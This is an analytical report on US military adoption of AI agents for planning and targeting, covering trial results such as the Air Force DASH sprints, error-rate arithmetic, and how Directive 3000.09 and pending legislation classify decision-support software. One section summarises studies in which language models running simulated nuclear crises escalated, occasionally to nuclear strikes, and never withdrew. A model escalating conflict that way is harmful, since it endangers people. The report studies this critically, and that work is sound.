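Stanley's office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, also oversees the effort to move from such tools to agents across the force. The plan dates from 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). The strategy creates seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users due within six months.

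| Project | Stated purpose | Reported state in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI | Trials of semi-autonomous swarms |
| Agent Network | Agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the kill chain | Launch announced in June |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation, with data from live exercises | Under development |
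| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours | Under development |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Under development |
| GenAI.mil | Put commercial AI models in the hands of three million staff | In wide use |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop a method for deploying agents in office work | Under development |

Hegseth's instructions on pace matter more for certification than the list does. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered that the department be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, contracting, and hiring rules, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by statute.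 The measures of success he asked for include speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and "mission impact". The first three would improve if a headquarters adopted a system quickly and used it constantly, even if the system were unreliable.

GenAI.mil is the most widely used of the seven. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 to give its staff commercial chatbots, and by May 2026 it had 1.2 million users. About 30,000 people had received training on it, or one for every 40 users. Staff can also build agents there. Stanley reported more than 60,000 agents in May, and Williams, in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, later put the total above 100,000, all on unclassified networks and mostly for routine paperwork. With about 25,000 sessions a day, there are four agents for every daily session, so many of them probably sit idle. Stanley's examples aren't all clerical,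 and include agents that give staff real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict.

### Thunderforge and Agent Network

Thunderforge is the American project closest to the planning agent described in the previous section. DIU awarded Scale AI a prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril supplying its Lattice software platform and Microsoft supplying a language model. The Indo-Pacific and European commands were to use it first, for campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. DIU planned to extend it to the other combatant commands if it met expectations.

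The Indo-Pacific Command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes an experimental system in which several agents critique a war plan from different military domains and flag weaknesses that the planners missed. Critiquing a plan is a more modest task than writing one, and probably a safer one, since officers can easily discard a bad criticism. Ten months after the contract, Tadross and Jonker still described Thunderforge's larger functions in the future tense, writing that agents "will be designed" to run simulations overnight.

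Other trials have put AI into existing staff work. In November 2025, US Space Command gathered more than 70 leaders to draft parts of its 2026 campaign order with three AI tools (Oxford, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*, 2026). The US Army is developing its Next Generation Command and Control with two divisions, the 25th in Hawaii and the 4th in Colorado. The system is meant to make data easier to reach, and it adds AI applications. At a symposium in May 2026, the retired general Neil Thurgood described command and control as a modular system under continuous upgrade (EIN Presswire, *LANPAC 2026*, 2026). An approval tied to one configuration would be a poor fit for a system that keeps changing.

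Agent Network deals more directly with targets. Stanley told Congress in May that his office had launched all seven pace-setting projects, but the Department of War announced the launch of Agent Network on 25 June. That was two weeks before the strategy's deadline for a first demonstration. The project's partners are the Pacific, Southern and European commands, and its suppliers are Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for orchestrating agents. The department says the agents will turn what they find into options "within seconds". According to MeriTalk, the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

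The department promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight throughout development, and human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". Its announcement doesn't name a tester, a standard or a result that would stop the programme, and it doesn't explain how long a commander should take over an option that arrives in seconds. These details may exist in classified documents, but the public commitment is too general for outsiders to check.

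Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports some doubts about the project. Vishal Sikka, former chief executive of the software company SAP, had argued in 2025 that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so it must fail at tasks that need more. That limits a single short answer more than it limits an agent, which can spread a problem over many steps or hand it to a conventional program. A Pentagon intelligence-security official who is not part of Agent Network said that so many offices are now building agents that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge, and governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

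### Allies, Ukraine and China

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, six months after first outlining what it needed. By spring 2026 the system was running at the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium and at its command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands. Vice Admiral James Morley of the Norfolk command told Janes (2026) that spring that "we are at the foothills" of understanding what it could do. On 22 June 2026 the system reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability, meaning it met all the requirements of NATO's operational command. NATO's security accreditation board separately cleared it for the classified network.

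Accreditation concerns whether Maven is secure enough to run on the network, and neither decision establishes that its advice is sound. The only exercise use NATO describes in any detail was in Steadfast Deterrence 2026, where Maven automated the exercise script and the opposing force's responses. NATO's version can run any AI model, including those from Meta and the French company Mistral, so two headquarters using Maven may be getting their answers from different models.

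Britain announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 to develop AI for decision-making and targeting. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* values it at up to £750 million over five years, but that figure is the size of the opportunities the partners identified, not a sum Britain has committed to spend.

Unlike either, Ukraine's Delta grew out of a volunteers' map rather than a large contract for a finished platform. The Americans have built separate systems to support Ukraine from outside. Stanley lists a shared registry for coordinating weapons, training and logistics, and a digital workspace that the United States, NATO and the European Union use for security assistance. He also told Congress that his office and the European Command were developing an "agentic warfighting" initiative intended to improve decision-making and automate processes with AI.

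Participants in the American debate cite China mainly as a reason to move quickly. Tadross and Jonker write that China is reorganising its forces around "intelligentized warfare" and "command brains" meant to overwhelm an opponent's decision-making. They name no system that a Chinese headquarters has fielded, and their company gains from the comparison. Stanley cited expert estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150–300 billion in the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI. This investment is evidence of capacity, but it doesn't show that Chinese commanders plan or choose targets faster than American ones.

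### Autonomous Warfare Command

The newest American plans bring decision support closer to the weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The timetable was set two months later in a memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial operating capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

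The command handles drones rather than staff work, but the two increasingly share software. Major General Christopher Norrie, acting commander of the US Army in Europe and Africa, said in December 2026 that he wanted "autonomous kill webs" in which satellites detect a target, ground robots and tethered drones locate it, and strike drones destroy it, all controlled from a single station. DeCamp reports that Norrie has put these elements into the army's exercises for 2027. Stanley's office is analysing combat footage to identify enemy equipment and coordinate large drone swarms, work that he described to Congress as "decision support".

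## How AI-made plans have performed in trials

Judging whether an AI tool gives good advice requires knowing how the same staff would have done without it. Trials can test this, but figures for how much a force used the tool in a war can't show it. In trials so far, AI tools have produced options far faster than people, and usually many more of them. The evidence on quality is weaker. In one US Air Force experiment, the best tool did much better than the officers, but in an earlier one, a general found that some of the quickly produced plans would not have worked. Most of the trials also used tidy data and few problems, so they are better evidence of typical performance than of rare, serious mistakes.

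### The Air Force's battle-management sprints

Much of the public evidence comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. Air battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In each experiment, developers, mostly from private companies, build software for one part of that job, and military crews work through simulated problems with and without it. In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for three such tasks in a larger experiment called MASH.

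| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what could be done about a target or other object | Baseline | One-seventh of the decision time, three times the valid solutions | Machine errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Officially on par with people; some options not viable |
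| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One tasking in 50–60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | No scores published |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that American and Canadian crews in DASH 1 worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. The aided run always came second, so the crews had already had some practice, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain in speed. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, reported that machine errors were on par with human error. If he meant the error rate, three times as many valid solutions came with about three times as many invalid ones, which someone has to identify.

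The volume of solutions was much greater in DASH 2. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew that spent a minute checking each solution from one vendor would need 100 hours. A fielded tool would presumably rank the options and show only a few, so the ranking would matter more than the total. The department also reported that changing one algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The developers evidently understood what had gone wrong, but only a test on new problems would show how well the corrected tool works.

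Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, was more guarded a few days later, telling reporters that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Claude attributed such errors to the two-week coding period and expected later versions to take the missing factors into account.

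His account doesn't necessarily contradict the official one. Software can match people's accuracy and still produce many bad plans if people also produce many, and neither account includes the share of human plans that were viable in DASH 2. One response is to limit the tools to narrow uses. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that officers can then still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*).

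The most striking result on quality came from DASH 3, in which seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British crews on problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the crews'. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs.

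Ohlund gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most of the crews had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. The crews worked under deliberate time pressure with unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data, after reading about 20 pages of background. The software received the same documents, but the company whose tool scored 97% had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its program could use.

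Some of those conditions would recur in a war. Crews would face unfamiliar problems with little time, and a computer that retains every detail of 20 pages would have a real advantage. Clean data would be harder to reproduce in a headquarters where two commands may hold different copies of the same target list. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. DASH 3 was therefore a weak test of whether developers had fixed the kind of error that Claude described.

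The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% describes the crews in general. The winner's score probably includes some luck, but outsiders can't estimate how much because the Air Force's account gives neither the other tools' scores nor the number of plans behind the percentages. A lieutenant who took part called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

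MASH joined three of these steps. One tool recommended options for dealing with a target, another ranked the available capabilities, and a third added the supporting forces. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote an "orchestrator" to pass data between them. Here the word means a shared interface for different companies' software, not the controlling part of a planning agent. The comparison in the table comes from Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). He compared the tool's performance with his team's a week earlier, so his figure includes any gains from what the team learned in between.

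Mistakes can accumulate along such a chain. If each step were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrected anything, about 91% of plans (0.97³) would get through three steps without an error, and about 67% would get through all 13. This is only a rough guide, because real errors aren't independent and officers would catch some of them. Still, a high score on one step can't replace a test of the whole sequence. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the MASH data was still under way and that early trends showed a large gain in speed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

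The Air Force ran these experiments and judged the results itself. In MASH, the battle managers also acted as expert evaluators, while developers sat behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but it meant the evaluators were no longer independent. None of the Air Force's accounts describes an enemy who adapted to the plans. A later sprint came closer to wartime conditions by changing the rules of engagement during the scenario, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic but harder to assess, since two experienced officers may disagree about whether a plan is viable.

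### Planning by a whole staff

The DASH problems took crews minutes, while a joint staff may plan a campaign for weeks. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes an early attempt to draft such plans with a language model, developed at the US Army's research laboratory. The system gave the model excerpts from military doctrine and a description of the mission in text and images. It returned draft courses of action within seconds and revised them when the commander commented. Goecks compared it with an expert human and with programs that learn by trial and error, in a militarised version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Playing out a plan in a game shows whether it works under the game's rules, but those rules are much simpler than real war.

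By 2026 students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College were using a similar method for real staff products. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), by an instructor and a student at the college, describes a comparison on one scenario. Fourteen students did mission analysis in the ordinary way, while two others built AI agents on a Palantir platform. One agent covered the general estimates, another covered the enemy and terrain, and a third combined their work into a problem statement, a mission statement and a timeline. A fourth turned these products into a briefing.

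The larger group took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. That is roughly 70 person-hours against four. The paper rated the AI briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% excluding the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. It rated the AI's problem and mission statements clearer than the students'.

"Equivalence" is an awkward measure because 100% meant an exact match with the human products. A better answer could therefore lose marks, and a danger that both teams missed would not lower the score. The paper names no independent scorers, and with only one team on each side, the effect of the software can't be separated from the abilities of the people. Mission analysis also comes before any fighting, so the plan was not tested against an enemy.

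The most worrying result is that the AI briefing left out risk assessments. The paper attributes this to gaps in the agents' instructions, which a later version could easily correct. Still, the fourth agent worked only from the other agents' products and had no access to the original orders, so it had little chance of detecting what they had omitted. A commander could have received a clear, well-organised briefing that did not cover the plan's risks.

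Claims for Thunderforge, the Pentagon's campaign-planning project, are harder to assess. Scale AI, the project's main contractor, advertises a 36% reduction in time. *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, a Scale AI sales page, applies the figure to mission analysis. The company's sponsored advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* applies it to "strategic and operational planning time", which is much broader. If mission analysis took a quarter of total planning time, shortening it by 36% would reduce the total by only 9%.

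The fullest version of the claim appears in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book. It attributes the result to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" and adds that the quality of the work matched or exceeded that of control groups. A control group would make this test better designed than most of the trials described here. But the summary doesn't name the organisation, give the number of teams or explain how quality was scored. It mentions Thunderforge alongside the test without stating that the teams used Thunderforge.

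Until the tester publishes its methods, the 36% is best treated as the vendor's account. The figure is plausible, since it would cut the staff college's five hours to a little over three, a smaller gain than the students reported. *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), Scale AI's paper for European governments, describes the company's agents as "already working in U.S. combatant commands" but leaves operational evidence to later papers. NATO's transformation command, ACT, has also tested planning software on substitutes for real data, using unclassified scenarios to evaluate a tool called Onebrief.

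### Language models in simulated crises

Other experiments put language models in charge of countries to examine their judgment under threat, which a count of viable plans hardly measures. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models run fictional countries, and all five showed some tendency to escalate, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. In the same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a wargame. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed markedly on particular actions. All of these models are now old, but later studies would do well to repeat the comparison with experts.

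In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Unlike in the planning trials, each model faced an opponent that could react. Payne found sophisticated strategic reasoning, some of it consistent with classic theories of how states make commitments and misread each other. He also found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible. All-out strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models under pressure sometimes reduced the level of violence.

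This doesn't show what a headquarters would do with the same models. Payne's models made a leader's decisions themselves, whereas a planning agent drafts options that officers can reject. A model may also treat a simulated war, in which nobody dies, as a game to win. People can be aggressive in wargames too, so without human players in the same crisis, it's hard to tell how much of the escalation comes from the models rather than the scenario.

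The missing withdrawals could still matter to a staff, because a planning agent with the same tendency might produce a shortlist with three ways to attack and no way to withdraw. An officer who knows about the tendency can ask for a withdrawal option. It is unclear whether the pattern persists in later models, but more tests are appearing. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

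### Average quality and rare, severe errors

A viability score counts every bad plan equally. A plan that leaves a bomber short of fuel lowers the score as much as one that sends it to bomb a hospital, and the second plan lowers it only if the graders notice the hospital. Someone deciding whether to let software influence strikes needs to know how often it makes the worse mistake, which an average of 97% doesn't show.

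The harm also depends on whether people catch the error. Among N plans, the number of faulty ones that get through is

N × p × m

where p is the share of plans with a fault and m is the share of those faults that reviewers miss. Suppose a headquarters reviews 1,000 plans at the DASH 3 rates, so that 520 of the human plans and 30 of the AI's are faulty. If reviewers miss 1% of faults in either set, about five bad human plans and less than one bad AI plan get through, and the software is much safer. But suppose that the AI's faults are so subtle that reviewers miss a quarter of them. Then seven or eight bad AI plans get through, more than from the people, despite the far better score.

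Those miss rates are invented, and the published trial results don't include real ones. There is some reason to expect a difference, since Breaking Defense notes that correcting subtle errors takes more expertise. How readily people accept a machine's advice would also affect m.

Rare errors are hard to find by running more ordinary trials. If a tool made a severe error in one plan out of every 1,000, a test of 100 plans would have a 90% chance of showing none. The US Army's fires commander in Europe expects 1,500 targets a day in a war with Russia. With one plan for each target, the tool would make three severe errors every two days on average.

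To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, a tester needs a run of n plans without a severe error, where n is large enough that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, a tester needs about 3/p plans without a severe error to show with 95% confidence that such errors affect less than a fraction p of plans. Showing that they affect fewer than one plan in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 plans without one. The 6,000 solutions from a DASH 2 vendor don't count as 6,000 independent tests, because they answered only about 20 problems. A tool that ignores cloud could make the same mistake in all 300 of its answers to a problem with bad weather. If the tester counts problems instead, even a perfect record on 20 of them is compatible with a severe failure on up to 14% of similar problems. The calculation also assumes that the test problems are a fair sample of those in a war, and that a tool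 that handles a problem once will handle it again. The second assumption is doubtful for agents whose answers vary between runs.

Testers can write problems that are likely to cause rare errors, instead of waiting for them to occur by chance, and grade each failure by the damage it would do. In one such problem, analysts might move a fuel depot to the no-strike list halfway through planning. The results would show whether a tool can handle dangers the testers already know about, but they would not give a wartime error rate, because such problems would be much more common in the test than in a war. Human staffs should take the same test, because without their results nobody can tell whether one severe error in 1,000 plans would be a new danger or an improvement on what headquarters do now.

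## When decision support counts as part of a weapon

A tool's legal category largely determines which tests it must pass and which approvals it needs before a military can use it. In the United States, an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs a legal review and realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and some autonomous weapons also need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Software that isn't part of a weapon doesn't have to meet these requirements, though it must still follow others, such as network security rules.

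The legal review of a counter-drone system depends on whether it is a weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that under a September 2026 order, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Yet a sensor that mistakes an airliner for a drone can contribute to the airliner being shot down. An AI agent that proposes targets can also contribute to a mistaken strike, and whether it counts as a weapon is less clear than it is for a sensor.

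### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls a weapon system autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets on its own, even when an operator is watching and could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not "any tank of this model".

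Software that helps an operator find targets doesn't make a weapon autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the ones she has selected and time the shot, as long as she keeps control over the decision to select. If the software highlights forty vehicles and she picks three, the weapon remains semi-autonomous. The directive sets no minimum time for her to look at them and doesn't require her to see what the software left out.

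The directive and these definitions apply only to weapon systems, and the directive also excludes unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities. The Pentagon's military dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services, personnel and means of delivery that make them self-sufficient. Software built into a missile battery easily fits that definition, but a planning agent that serves a whole headquarters fits it poorly, because every weapon in the force would still work without the agent. On a strict reading, the directive therefore covers a ranking algorithm inside a drone's control station but not the same algorithm in the Maven Smart System.

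| Category | Testing under the directive | Legal weapons review | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a weapon system | No | No | No |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon for certain defensive uses against objects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most other autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Before development and again before fielding |

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The research under secretary joins them for the first and the acquisition under secretary for the second. In the first review, they check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps engagements within a set time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they also check for test results, trained operators,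 a completed legal review and a way to detect changes in the system's data or use. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets can require a new review.

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days after each waiver, but gives Congress no power to block it. The notice must explain the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last, according to the provision as reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

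The directive provides a route for approving weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms that US policy does not prohibit them. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean deciding where and when to use a weapon without controlling each shot. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that, under it, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities.

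### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for reliable, controllable systems and for commanders who remain accountable. It doesn't specify what should change in the definitions.

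The deadline was 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because it has recently revised related rules without announcing the changes. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

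NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes one of those unannounced revisions, a new edition of the joint targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026. The doctrine predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that the Pentagon's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement and the prediction can both be true, because the passage on AI-initiated action is about the future.

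Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, told NOTUS that his team had written the directive to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But reliability is only part of the problem with decision support. A ranking tool would fall outside the directive whether or not it was reliable.

### Is targeting software itself a weapon?

In July 2026 Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argued that the Pentagon should use the revision to bring such software inside the definition. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

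1. The directive classifies a weapon by its function, which is to select and engage targets without further intervention, and not by what it is made of.
2. The software that directs drones and other weapons can combine sensor data, assign targets and determine what to strike and when. It will soon do so with no operator in the loop.
3. Such software therefore selects and engages targets in the directive's own sense.
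4. A definition that stops at the drone or missile leaves the lethal decision outside the rules on testing and accountability.

They conclude that "autonomous weapon system" should mean any agent, whether it sits in a munition or commands one, that once activated can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The claim about function is only partly right. The directive disregards what a weapon is made of, but its definition begins with "a weapon system that", so something must be a weapon system before its functions matter. Bondar and Mande want to drop this requirement, and they present doing so as following the directive's logic to its conclusion. Dropping it may be a good idea, but it would change that logic.

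Whether the software selects targets depends on what "select" means. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or specific group "for engagement". Maven's vision model identifies a vehicle as a possible target and the user decides whether to engage it, so under the directive the model cues the target and the user selects it. In practice the model also does much of the selecting, because the user chooses from what it shows her and cannot pick a launcher it missed. The directive has no term for this kind of influence.

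Human approval keeps most present systems outside even the wider definition, because that definition retains the phrase about further intervention. Covering Maven as the Pentagon describes it would require the further premise that an officer's approval means too little to count as intervention. Approval is real in one sense if nothing happens without it, but the officer must also be able to refuse, which requires some information from outside the software and enough time to use it. How much checking an officer can manage is an empirical question, and it may differ between a headquarters that handles ten targets a day and one that handles 1,500. If it does, the definition would classify the same software differently in each.

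CSIS also offers a much broader formulation, under which the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Nobody would then need to show that human approval is only a formality, but the directive would cover almost everything. Even an agent that schedules fuel deliveries can lead to destruction if the fuel goes to bombers. Pentagon staff have built more than 100,000 agents, mostly for paperwork, and someone would have to work out which of them qualify.

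Few people are available to do that work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were unfinished in April. If these offices had to examine fuel schedulers as well as strike planners, they would probably give each less attention. Staffing could improve, and a shortage of inspectors is a poor reason to declare something harmless. But the shortage is a reason to prefer a narrow definition that officials can apply, because they would mostly waive a wide one.

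Reclassifying targeting software as a weapon system would also achieve less than it appears to. If an officer still selected the targets, the software would be semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review. Reclassification would require a legal review, realistic testing and retesting after changes. Those are probably the most useful parts of the directive for a planning agent, but the Pentagon could require them without calling the agent a weapon.

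Bondar and Mande also cite the June memorandum, which treats AI as a "technology stack" and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable. The stack includes chips, cloud services and data labelling, so it can't be used to decide what counts as a weapon. But the memorandum's testing requirement applies to AI across the national security agencies, which supports testing targeting software properly whether or not it counts as a weapon.

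### Updating the definitions without an overhaul

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for keeping the directive's categories and clarifying their boundaries. In one example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander selected a specific group, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to it. If it may, the commander's selection gradually becomes a search by software, though no one has changed the weapon's category.

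A planning agent could produce a similar drift over days if a commander approves strikes on "the garrison's supply convoys" and the agent keeps counting more vehicles as part of those convoys as new reports arrive. A clearer rule on how narrowly a target group must be defined, and when an approval expires, would help in both cases.

Just Security also points out that policy, as well as engineering, can keep a weapon semi-autonomous. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. A force could remove that step without buying new hardware. The directive partly addresses this. Its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode intended for autonomous operation, and commanders need specific approval to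 modify a weapon to operate outside its exemption.

Just Security finds it unclear how agentic decision support, meaning AI that plans, tests and carries out multi-step actions, would be classified, and asks the Pentagon to address this in the update to the directive. Like CSIS, it expects autonomy to move from individual weapons into the software that connects them. The main difference is that CSIS wants to extend one definition to cover the software, while Just Security wants the Pentagon to sort systems by their operational context. Sorting by context would be more demanding for the people who write the directive, but it has a better chance of separating a strike planner from a fuel scheduler.

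### What Congress may add

A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would instead treat decision support as a category separate from autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have to update its policy on both autonomous weapons and AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The second category includes AI used for operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations. The Pentagon would have a year to set requirements for approval, testing, override and record-keeping, in proportion to each system's autonomy and the consequences of its use.

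Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension to mission planning a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The extension would remove the need to settle whether a ranked list is a weapon before deciding how to test it. It would leave the Pentagon to write nearly all of the requirements, and the draft lets current programmes continue in the meantime. The draft would also put into law Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new AI systems, at least for the department's shared platforms. It requires those systems to comply with existing test rules, but the new rules for decision support could arrive a year after the software.

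The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more detailed text on 10 June. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), it would write the directive's review process into law and specify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection. For a planning agent, these records could matter more than the ability to intervene, because the agent may have finished its part in a bad plan before anyone wants to stop it. The text relies on the Pentagon's independent operational testers, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

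Other members have proposed narrower bills. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill from two Democrats and a Republican that would leave the final decision on lethal force to humans. A Senate bill on the GovInfo website defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. To count as autonomous under the directive, a weapon must both select and engage targets, but this bill would also count a weapon system that only identifies them. The bill's definition still covers only weapon systems, so a standalone planning tool could again fall outside it.

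None of these provisions was law in early December 2026. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon was still planning to work with Congress that month on legal authorities for its new Autonomous Warfare Command.

### Legal weapons reviews

The classification problem also arises in international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers any new weapon, means or method of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, China and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States and Israel are not, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 extends these reviews to modifications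 of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The treaty doesn't define "means" or "method" and prescribes no procedure for reviewing them. On a narrow reading, a means of warfare is something a force attacks with, such as a weapon or the aircraft that carries it. Decision support is then closer to a map or an intelligence report. Commanders have always relied on these, and mistakes in them have killed many people, but states don't generally submit each new map to a weapons review. Supporters of this reading can also point out that the law governs every attack, whichever tools the staff used. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful.

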